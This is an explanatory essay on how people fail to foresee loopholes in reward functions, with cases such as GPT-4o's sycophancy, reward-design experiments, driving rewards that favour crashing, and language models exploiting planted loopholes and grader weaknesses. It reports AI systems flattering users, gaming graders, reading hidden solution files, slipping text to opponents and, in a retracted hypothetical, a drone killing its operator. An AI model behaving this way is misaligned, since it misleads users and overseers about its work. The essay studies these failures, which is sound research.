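In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals, which cover matters such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users can't rate the answers a model writes during training, so OpenAI presumably trained a reward model to predict their ratings. The update also included changes related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened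 the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 2 points more than a flattering one, and three changes each favor the flattering answer by 0.8 points. The honest answer still wins by 1.2 points with any one change and by 0.4 with any two, but with all three the flattering answer wins by 0.4. A designer who tested the changes one at a time, or even in pairs, would find nothing wrong.

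OpenAI tested the whole update before releasing it, and its standard evaluations generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. A model that had learned to please users would do well in such a trial, so the results could not show that this had become a problem.

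The best warning came from experienced staff, who talk with a new model before its launch. Some of them said that this model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style, and the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favorable numbers, and it launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

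The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had foreseen this kind of failure in general terms. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. But OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in the evaluations it used to decide on releases. The episode is therefore better evidence of how a company acts on a vague warning than of whether people can predict what an objective rewards.

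### The goblin habit

OpenAI's staff took months to explain another unwanted habit. Beginning with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select in ChatGPT. Its instructions asked the model to be playful and to undercut pretension, but the published part doesn't mention creatures.

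OpenAI investigated GPT-5.1 after users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but this didn't seem alarming at the time. A few months later, staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response had nearly 80 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

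OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher. OpenAI had not intended this preference or known about it. It describes the signal only as a "reward signal", which could mean a learned reward model or a model judging by written instructions. If it was the latter, the goblins would be another case of a model applying a sensible rule in an unexpected way.

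OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins grew in nearly the same proportion when it was not. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples in later training, so the next version can learn a rewarded quirk from them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. To foresee this, a designer would have needed to predict both what the reward favored and where else the behavior would appear.

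A single goblin metaphor may not have been an exploit, since OpenAI may have wanted that sort of playful language. The problem was repetition, because a grader that scores one answer at a time can give each metaphor a high score even when the model uses the same one again and again. A designer could have worried about repetition in general but would have had little reason to expect goblins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and staff testing it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, immediately noticed that it kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to talk about the six creatures OpenAI had identified, "or other animals or creatures", unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The Decoder's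 *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full.

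## Experiments on people who write objectives

To measure how often designers miss what their objectives reward, researchers have to give one task to many people, or check every objective in a defined set, and count the failures. Cases like the circling boat and the goblins can't show how often this happens. Only a few studies have counted failures this way, and each tests something slightly different.

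### Thirty people and four numbers

The most direct experiment is by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They asked 30 people to design a reward for an agent on a small grid, with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. At each of 200 steps the agent can move one square, eat or drink. It counts as hungry on every step except those on which it has just eaten. It can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to be hungry on as few steps as possible, so the agent should drink, walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty, and walk back.

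Participants wrote the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. They had an hour and thought aloud as they worked. Each received $40, and the ten whose final choices trained the best agents received another $10.

The participants Booth and colleagues call experts were mostly students at four American research universities. There were 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students, 7 advanced undergraduates and 1 postdoctoral researcher. To qualify, they had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth.

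Booth and colleagues judged each reward function by the behavior that would earn the most reward under it, not by what the participant's own agents had learned. They calculated that behavior almost exactly with value iteration, then measured how long it kept the agent fed. They counted the reward function as valid if this behavior did as well as the best behavior for the task itself.

| Participants | Valid with food and water in neighboring corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
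|---|---|---|
| 12 people, 6 × 6 grid | 10 | 4 |
| 18 people, 4 × 4 grid | 15 | 10 |
| All 30 | 25 (83 percent) | 14 (47 percent) |

Seventeen percent failed on the easy layouts and 53 percent on the hard ones. Booth and colleagues had switched to a smaller grid after watching the first 12 people struggle.

A reward of 1 on each step when the agent is fed and 0 on each step when it is hungry expresses the goal exactly, and every algorithm offered to participants could learn from it. But 97 percent of participants added shaping rewards, such as points for not being thirsty.

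### Why drinking forever wins

One participant, P25, chose these numbers:

| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Fed, but thirsty | −0.35 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 |

Booth and colleagues found that the best behavior under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the reward ranks the states in an order that looks sensible, with fed and not thirsty as the best and hungry and thirsty as the worst. An agent that only drinks is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 points per step, or 60 points in 200 steps, without eating once.

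By comparison, a trip to the food on the smaller grid can take nine steps when the agent has to walk between opposite corners. If it is lucky enough not to get thirsty on the way, it can eat for ten steps on average before it gets thirsty again.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eating, not thirsty | 9 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| Eating, on the step when thirst returns | 1 | −0.35 |
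| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × −1 = −9 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 2.65 |

An agent that stays at the water earns 29 × 0.3 = 8.7 points in the same time. Most trips go worse than this one, because the chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 39 percent. If the agent turns back whenever it gets thirsty on the way, it loses about 0.08 points per step on average, so it scores higher by staying at the water and never eating.

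The distance matters because the walk back lowers the average points per step so much. With a three-step walk, the same calculation gives about 0.32 points per step for fetching food, slightly more than the 0.30 for drinking. Another participant, P23, chose −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the same four states.

| Reward function | Walk between food and water | Points per step for drinking forever | Points per step for fetching food |
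|---|---|---|---|
| P25 | 3 steps | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| P25 | 9 steps | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| P23 | 3 steps | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| P23 | 9 steps | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 1 if fed, 0 if hungry | 3 steps | 0 | 0.53 |
| 1 if fed, 0 if hungry | 9 steps | 0 | 0.23 |

These figures ignore discounting, but they agree with Booth and colleagues' finding that P23's reward function is valid when the food and water are in neighboring corners and invalid when they are in opposite ones. As with CoastRunners, the same rule can be good or bad depending on the map, but here the designers knew the map would vary. The food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained an agent, and the reward was supposed to work for all 12 arrangements. In four of these, the food and water were in opposite corners, so a participant who trained four agents had about a 20 percent chance of never seeing such an arrangement.

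### Rating states instead of adding up totals

Booth and colleagues coded everything the participants said and found that 83 percent chose at least some of their numbers by rating how good each state was. One participant, P25, reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best and should get the maximum of 1, being hungry and thirsty was worst and should get −1, and the other two states lay somewhere between. These ratings reflect how good it is for the agent to be in a state, but the return also depends on how long the agent can stay there and what it has to go through to reach a better state.

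Only 30 percent of the participants mentioned rewards adding up over time. Booth and colleagues concluded that neglecting this was the main cause of invalid reward functions. They based this on the participants' spoken reasoning, and they don't report how many of those who did consider totals ended up with valid rewards. But the explanation fits P25's numbers and an earlier study by Knox and Stone, in which non-experts giving feedback to a learning agent were similarly short-sighted.

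Thinking about totals did not always help. P23 identified the exploit, saying that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go" because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's reward function gave 0.5 points for that state. Booth and colleagues don't say whether P23 made the remark before or after choosing the rewards, so P23 may have spotted the problem too late, or thought that a reward of 1 for eating would outweigh the 0.5. It does on the easy layouts, but to know whether it also does on the hard ones, P23 would have had to do a calculation like the one for P25.

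### What the 53 percent measures

The 53 percent is the best available estimate of how often people with some training write an objective whose optimum is wrong, but it comes from only 30 people. Even if they were typical, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70 percent.

The participants' goal was also slightly different from what the test measured. The bonus went to participants whose agents performed best after training, so they had little reason to care what a perfect optimizer would do with the reward. Someone could knowingly add points for drinking as a hint for a weak learner, much as Ben left the juggling trick in the parcel rule because he didn't expect the arm to find it. Booth and colleagues also calculated each optimum with the participant's own discount factor. A low discount factor would make a distant meal count for little, so some of the failures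 may have come from this setting instead of the four numbers.

Other features of the experiment suggest the failure rate could be higher elsewhere. The participants knew the rules of the environment, had only four numbers to choose, and could watch what their agents did before submitting. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. Designers of real systems have more time, but their objectives have many more parts, and they work with environments that nobody fully understands. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

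Seeing the agents' behavior was less useful than it sounds, because how well a reward function works depends heavily on the optimizer. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions while changing only the discount factor. One function gave 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 runs of 200 steps each, its agents were fed for a total of about 12,600 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, but about 94,300 with a factor of 0.8. The rankings of all the functions by results under these two factors had a correlation of only 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings.

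The participants ran into the same problem. Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid on the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

### Nine rewards for self-driving cars

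Professional teams had more time than Booth's participants, and their published reward functions can be checked in a similar way. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers and chose 10 for close study. In one of these, collisions appeared impossible. The other nine are the reward functions mentioned earlier, seven of which give a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. The returns for five of those seven show how wide the margins were.

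| Reward function | Crash halfway | Car stays parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, an urban driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, trained in CARLA | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout driving | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway driving and overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Driving that chooses high-level maneuvers | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |

The figures for CARLA come from a formula with five terms. The car earns 1 point for each meter of progress along the route and 0.05 points for each kilometer per hour of increase in speed. It loses 2 points for moving fully onto the sidewalk or into the opposite lane. It also loses 0.00002 points per unit of collision damage, which Knox and colleagues assume ranges from 0 to 1, so destroying the car lowers the score as much as losing 0.02 millimeters of progress. If the car drives 500 meters, speeds up from 0 to 60 kilometers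 per hour, leaves its lane and is destroyed, it gets 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501 points.

Knox and colleagues then asked how many crashes the remaining two reward functions would accept. One, for crossing intersections, gives about −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time runs out and 0.8 for a successful crossing. Let p be the share of attempts that succeed. Driving and waiting are equally good when

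0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.835, or about five successes for every crash. A car that did slightly better than this would be right, according to the reward, to keep driving. The other function is stricter and demands about 25 successes per crash, but each trip is only 40 meters long. That comes to roughly one crash per kilometer. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, this is still 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

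Although these rewards can score a crash above staying parked, a successful drive earns the most in every row of the table. A car that can learn to reach its destination safely should therefore do so, and the flaw matters only when it can't. For example, a car caught in a snowstorm would drive on even if it was sure to crash halfway. Booth's participants made a more serious mistake, since the highest-scoring behavior under many of their rewards was the wrong one.

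Some of the teams may also have had a reason for the low penalties. A car that loses many points for each collision early in training may learn that it is safest not to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could write down the true penalty, begin training with a smaller one, and raise it as the car improves. In most of the closely studied papers that used shaping rewards, the teams judged their trained cars by other measures, such as how often they crashed, which suggests that they didn't regard the reward as a complete statement of what they wanted.

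It is therefore fairly clear that the seven failures happened because the teams didn't check, rather than because people can't foresee such problems. There is no sign that any of the teams did the few lines of arithmetic that reveal the flaw. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had started with a weighted sum of terms, trained a car, looked at what it did, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. They relied on repair, as Carla did with her parcel arm. This seems to have worked for the obvious problems, since Knox and colleagues saw no blatant exploits among the trained cars and suspect that trial and error had removed them.

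Some loopholes remained. One team rewarded its racing car for staying near the center of the track, and reported that the car missed the fastest line through the course because it always kept to the middle.

The study has limits. Knox and colleagues picked the 10 papers arbitrarily from the 19. Only one described its task completely, so the researchers had to ask the other papers' authors for details and make assumptions, such as the length of a route. One of the seven functions that preferred a crash was for a racing video game, where safety on real roads is not relevant. The researchers also ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. They expect that other reasonable assumptions would give the same overall result, and most of the margins in the table are wide enough to make this believable.

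### Walking rewards that accept a backward hop

Knox and colleagues tested rewards by imagining bad behavior and adding up its score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) programmed bad behavior and ran it to test two rewards that people had written for HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) mainly covers methods in which language models write a reward function, train a robot on it, look at the results and try again. Each task also comes with a human-written reward, which the language model never sees. The researchers use this reward to score the robots, and several of the methods use it to choose which attempt to develop further, so the search process optimizes for it.

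For the walking task, the human-written reward multiplies terms for an upright, standing posture, a forward speed of up to 1 meter per second, and low effort. For crawling, it replaces the posture terms with terms for keeping the body low and staying inside a tunnel. Two raters watched videos of 67 trained robots attempting these tasks. Nine scored above 75 percent on the human-written reward, and the raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. Many of the robots flailed frantically.

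This could have been a quirk of training, so the researchers also scripted two behaviors by hand, hopping while facing backward and rocking in place. Both scored about as highly as the nine trained robots. The backward hop exposes a flaw in the wording of the reward, not in the simulator, because none of the listed terms concerns which way the robot faces or how its legs move.

The raters were two of the paper's authors. They didn't know which method had produced each video, but they knew the purpose of the study. Across all tasks, their ratings of naturalness agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.54), compared with 0.83 for whether the robot had completed the task. There was little room for disagreement on the humanoid tasks, where 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible score. A larger panel would probably also have rated behavior such as hopping backward as unnatural.

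What the people who wrote the rewards intended is less certain. They may have wanted only a robot that stays upright and moves at the right speed. If so, an ugly gait would be a legitimate solution, like that of the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows, though rocking in place is harder to defend. The two rewards also can't be used to estimate how often designers fail, because the researchers examined them after noticing that high-scoring robots moved strangely.

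Another of their examples, with more obvious consequences, comes from Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks. A robot arm learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the task's human-written reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reward included terms for contact force, so its designers had given force some thought. The robot scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent the patient's preferences. Someone had apparently foreseen the danger, but using the main reward alone left that knowledge out.

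### Judging whether a list is complete

A designer who checks her objective has to decide when she has checked enough. If she has listed six ways it could fail and fixed them all, the remaining danger depends on the failures she hasn't thought of.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how people judge lists of possible failures. A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to organize the ways a system can fail, and theirs covered the ways a car can fail to start. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), some students saw a tree with six named causes and a seventh branch for "All Other Problems". Others saw the same tree without three of the named causes. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

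Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8 of every 100 failures to "All Other Problems". One shortened tree left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, so this branch also had to cover those causes. If the students who saw it had noticed what was missing, they would have assigned the branch about 46.8. They assigned it only roughly 16, twice the original figure, and attributed most of the difference to the remaining named causes. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

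Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. They surely knew that ignition problems stop cars from starting, but they failed to notice when these were left out, much like the experts who never thought to exclude a lens 20 meters thick.

Psychologists have disagreed about the reason. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, called availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people underrate causes that don't come to mind. Ambiguity presumably means that people aren't sure which branch a cause belongs to, so they may put an ignition fault under the battery. And if the tree seems credible, people may assume that whoever drew it included the important causes. Only availability would easily apply to a designer reading her own objective, since she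 wrote it and knows how carefully.

Slovic and colleagues also report that people are too confident in their judgments. In one experiment, people chose which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, which imply being right 99 percent of the time, they were right 73 percent of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges did. A designer's confidence that no loopholes remain may be similarly unreliable, although none of these experiments involved objectives or optimizers.

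The fault-tree experiments also gave participants an easier task than foresight, which was to divide 100 failures among the branches they were given. The instructions were less helpful in one respect, though, because they didn't ask participants to suggest new branches. A mechanic asked to name five more reasons why a car won't start would probably have mentioned the ignition.

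## Whether the collected cases are a fair sample

Researchers have run few experiments on designers, so arguments about human foresight rely mostly on collected cases. Many of the best-known cases appear in the anecdotes of Lehman and colleagues or in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a spreadsheet maintained by Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. Both deliberately collect surprises or failures, so neither gives a failure rate.

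### How the collections came together

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers submitted a story only if they saw the call on a mailing list, remembered the story and thought it worth telling. Those whose fitness functions had always worked as intended had no failure to submit.

Many of the 32 anecdotes have nothing to do with loopholes. Only two of the collection's four groups cover fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing and bugs that evolution exploited. In the other two, evolution found a legitimate solution that the experimenters had not expected, or something that resembled living nature. Counted by their headings, 11 of the 27 stories belong to the first two groups. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless believe that a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for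 is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". Even if they are right about where surprises come from, that doesn't establish how many fitness functions are bad.

Krakovna combined several existing lists and then invited submissions through a public form. The spreadsheet includes only clear hacks, so it leaves out merely poor solutions and objectives that worked. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues wrote that such behaviors "are common" and put the number of examples at around 60.

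The two collections overlap. At least 12 of the spreadsheet's entries come from the anecdotes of Lehman and colleagues, and three of those are about Karl Sims's creatures, which fell over, twitched and clapped body parts together. Someone who added up both collections would therefore count some designers several times.

Details also change as people retell the cases. According to the spreadsheet, the simulated bicycle learned to circle the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circled its starting point. The discrepancy over Q\*bert matters more. Lehman and colleagues attribute the trick of luring an enemy off the platform to a bug that spared the agent the loss of a life, but according to the spreadsheet, killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life. If the spreadsheet is right, someone who knew the game's ordinary scoring rules could have worked out the exploit, whereas under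 Lehman and colleagues' account a designer would have needed to know about a bug.

Some entries are weakly supported. One comes from a tweet by someone who rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalized it for hitting its bumpers. It reportedly learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. The story is plausible, but readers can't check from a tweet what the owner had expected. Another entry describes an agent that made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge, with a note that this may be an intended feature.

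### The missing counts

Suppose designers have written N objectives, and in a share f of them they missed a loophole that the optimizer exploited. If each of these failures has a chance r of reaching a list, the list will have about N × f × r entries. Readers can count the entries, but they don't know N, f or r. The table below shows two hypothetical scenarios in which designers write 10,000 objectives and 60 failures become public.

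| Invented counts | Designers rarely fail | Designers usually fail |
|---|---|---|
| Objective worked as first written | 9,000 | 3,500 |
| Designer foresaw a loophole and closed it before any run | 900 | 500 |
| Designer missed a loophole, and the case reached a list | 60 | 60 |
| Designer missed a loophole and fixed it without a write-up | 35 | 4,500 |
| Designer missed a loophole and nobody ever noticed | 5 | 1,440 |
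| All objectives | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of objectives with a missed loophole | 1 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of loopholes caught in advance | 90 percent | 8 percent |

Suppose 60 percent of failures become famous in one world and 1 percent do in another. If the second world has 60 times as many failures, both have the same number of famous ones, and only that number is public.

The last row measures foresight better than the failure rate does, because a low failure rate may mean only that most objectives are easy to write. If the 900 objectives in the first column had contained no loopholes, the failure rate would still be 1 percent, but the designers would have caught nothing in advance.

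A stronger optimizer can also move an objective from one row to another. Gagné's evolutionary search did this to the lens specification, which had apparently survived an earlier search even though its wording was the same.

To calculate a rate, researchers have to choose the objectives before they know which ones failed. Booth and colleagues did this, so their figure of 53 percent on the hard layouts is a rate. No comparable count seems to exist for the objectives that designers write in ordinary work.

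Even if the list is not a fair sample, a single well-documented case disproves the claim that competent people never miss an exploit in a short objective. Dozens of cases from walking robots, video games, software repair and optics also make it hard to attribute such oversights to the habits of one field.

### Failures that nobody wrote up

Lehman and colleagues think most surprises in their field are never published. Many scientists consider surprise too subjective for a research paper, and the surprises were often irrelevant to the question under study or interfered with studying it. Papers also conventionally report only the final, successful experiments, and reviewers often penalize authors who do otherwise.

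One of their anecdotes shows how a failure can go unrecorded. In the video game NERO, players train robots, partly by putting up walls for the robots to learn to walk around. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. The team fixed the bug before releasing the polished game in 2005. Anyone who examined only that version would have put NERO in the top row of the table, and without the call for anecdotes the story might have stayed within the team.

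Knox and colleagues similarly suspect that trial runs had removed the blatant exploits from the self-driving cars. Each unreported repair would count as a failure of foresight, so the lists contain too few failures. They also contain no successes, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

The failures that reach a list are probably also unusual in kind, because a burning boat or a somersaulting creature makes a memorable video. The driving rewards that scored a crash above staying parked had no video to draw attention to them.

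Loopholes that nobody notices are the hardest to count. Ellefsen and his co-workers noticed that their best networks had almost no connections, which led them to discover that the networks were eating every second object. If evolution had left some useless connections in place, the same trick might have passed for learning. People who look for unnoticed loopholes do find them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) cites a Berkeley team's demonstration that exploits alone can earn near-perfect scores on some of the main benchmarks for AI systems.

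Lehman and colleagues propose a survey of how often researchers experience surprise, and consider measuring physiological signals while people work. To estimate a failure rate, the survey would also have to ask how many fitness functions each person had written. It would still miss loopholes that the respondents never noticed.

### Stories that did not happen

Some popular stories about objectives that went wrong never happened, or at least have no source. In one common version of the best known, the US Army has a neural network trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network sorts every photograph correctly but does no better than chance when the Pentagon tests it. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

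The writer Gwern Branwen spent years looking for the origin of this story and collected versions going back to 1992 in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They contradict each other about what the network was meant to distinguish (American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies) and what it picked up instead (the weather, the angle of the shadows, or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed). Branwen found no primary source and concluded that the story probably grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Fredkin later recalled suggesting that a network might only be telling bright pictures from dim ones. According to Branwen, the researchers had assembled their photographs in a way that avoided this problem.

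If Branwen is right, a listener who had seen the pictures pointed out a possible loophole that the designers had already closed. The real event would then be a small success for human foresight, though it became famous only as a failure.

A related story about a network that learned to recognize snow instead of wolves does have a source. But *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that the researchers trained this bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice its flaw. At least one later writer presented it as an accident.

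The most dramatic story comes from a 2023 talk in London by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied* reports that he described training a drone in simulation to destroy missile sites. In his account, the drone got points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator sometimes told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* adds that, as he told it, the trainers then took away points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communications tower the operator used to reach it.

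Hamilton soon withdrew the story. In the correction quoted in The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, he said that he "mis-spoke", that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run it. He added that nobody would need to run it to see that the story described a "plausible outcome".

The drone is therefore an example of people imagining an exploit, not of designers missing one. It is also unclear whether the exploit would work. In Hamilton's account the operator "would say yes, kill that threat". If the drone needs a yes before each attack, it can't earn any more points after killing the operator. The exploit works only if the drone may attack whenever nobody tells it not to. Because this was a thought experiment, there is no written reward or simulator to show which rule applied.

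Leaving out such stories would change little, because the main collections have better sources. Lehman and colleagues got their anecdotes from the people involved and describe the collection as fact-checked, and the spreadsheet gives an original source for nearly every entry.

### Loopholes planted on purpose

Because accidental loopholes are hard to count, some researchers build their own. Roth and colleagues started with 21 text-based games, such as Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, from a public collection for testing language models. They gave the model playing each game a simulated file system with loopholes planted in it. In the 13 single-player games, a file contained the solution. Five of these also had a bug in the rules, and the model could read the faulty code. For example, Wordle accepted a guess that was too short and filled in the missing letters correctly. In the eight two-player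 games, the model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

Because Roth and colleagues knew where each loophole was, a simple program could detect when a model used it. They had each of 12 models play every game in five sequences of three rounds, and counted a sequence as a hack if the model used a planted loophole at least once.

| Planted loophole | Average share of sequences with a hack |
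|---|---|
| File containing the solution | 12.7 percent |
| Bug in the rules | 34.8 percent |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5 percent |
| Slipping text to the opponent | 3.8 percent |
| Average of the four | 17.2 percent |

The 17.2 percent estimates how often a model uses a loophole that is already open. It doesn't measure how often designers leave loopholes by mistake, since these designers planted every loophole themselves. In ordinary tasks, the rate of exploits depends on both. If models exploit 2 percent of tasks, a tenth of the tasks might have a loophole that models use 20 percent of the time, or every task might have one that they use 2 percent of the time. Planting a loophole in every game fixes the share of games with loopholes at 100 percent, so the exploit rate depends only on how often models use them.

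The hack rate also varied for reasons unrelated to the designers' foresight. As in Thaman's tests, it mostly rose when the honest work got harder. It fell when the instructions prohibited hacking, though not to zero, and when the planted loophole was harder to exploit. Rates for individual models ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate test with ten consecutive rounds of Wordle, models often played several before they found the solution file.

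Some of the hacks are open to interpretation. The standard instructions told models to follow the game's rules but did not forbid opening other files. Roth and colleagues concede that a model may open a file out of curiosity, although some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them.

Their method also assumes that the original games have no bugs of their own. The detector checks only for planted loopholes, so if a model wins by exploiting a flaw that a game's authors overlooked, the win will appear in the results as legitimate.

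## How well loopholes can be predicted before training

Optimizers exploit only some of the loopholes open to them. Several recent studies have tried to predict which ones before training starts, and others have used software to search for loopholes.

### Counting how often a flaw pays off

Lyu and colleagues, who taught a small language model 14 patterns of worthless answer, reasoned that training can strengthen a pattern only if the model writes it and the grader rewards it. They therefore multiplied how often the starting model writes a pattern by how often the grader accepts it and by the number of answers the model writes at each training step. The result, which they call the pattern's *exposure*, is the number of undeserved rewards the pattern would earn per step at the start of training.

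To measure how often a grader accepts a pattern, they submitted an example of it as the answer to 471 math problems. To measure how often the model writes it, they had the starting model answer 4,000 times, which is about 5 percent of the answers it writes in a full run. In one run, with 256 answers per step, they had taught the model two patterns:

| Typical worthless answer | Share of the model's answers | Share the grader accepts | Exposure |
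|---|---|---|---|
| "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." | 2.13 percent | 61 percent | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 |
| "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" | 0.59 percent | 90 percent | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

A designer who tested only the grader would worry more about the theorems, because the grader accepts them nine times out of ten. But the model writes about the advanced algorithms more than three times as often, which gives that pattern the higher exposure. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the model would begin to exploit it at around step 82, and gave a range of 44 to 153. It did so at step 60. (They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of the model's test answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two checks in a row.)

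They compared exposure with its two components in three sets of runs. The main set had 12 runs in which the model exploited some pattern. In four further runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule that always rejected it, to imitate a repair. In another six, they taught the model only two patterns, which appeared in 3 to 3.8 percent of its training examples. They wrote down their predictions for the last two sets before training.

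| Runs in which the highest-ranked pattern was the first one exploited | Main runs (12) | One pattern blocked (4) | Two patterns taught (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Ranked by how often the grader accepts the pattern | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Ranked by how often the model writes it | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In five of the main runs, the exploited pattern was neither the most common one nor the one the grader accepted most often. This can happen when a pattern does fairly well on both measures. For example, a pattern that makes up 3 percent of answers and is accepted 60 percent of the time earns more total reward than one at 4 percent and 20 percent, or one at 1 percent and 90 percent.

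The 12 main runs are weaker evidence than they look because they began from only three versions of the starting model. The six runs with two patterns began from six different versions, but Lyu and colleagues picked the patterns so that exposure and one of its ingredients would favor different ones, and trained only versions in which exposure clearly favored one pattern. These runs are good evidence that both ingredients matter, but they don't show how often the prediction would hold when two patterns have nearly equal exposure.

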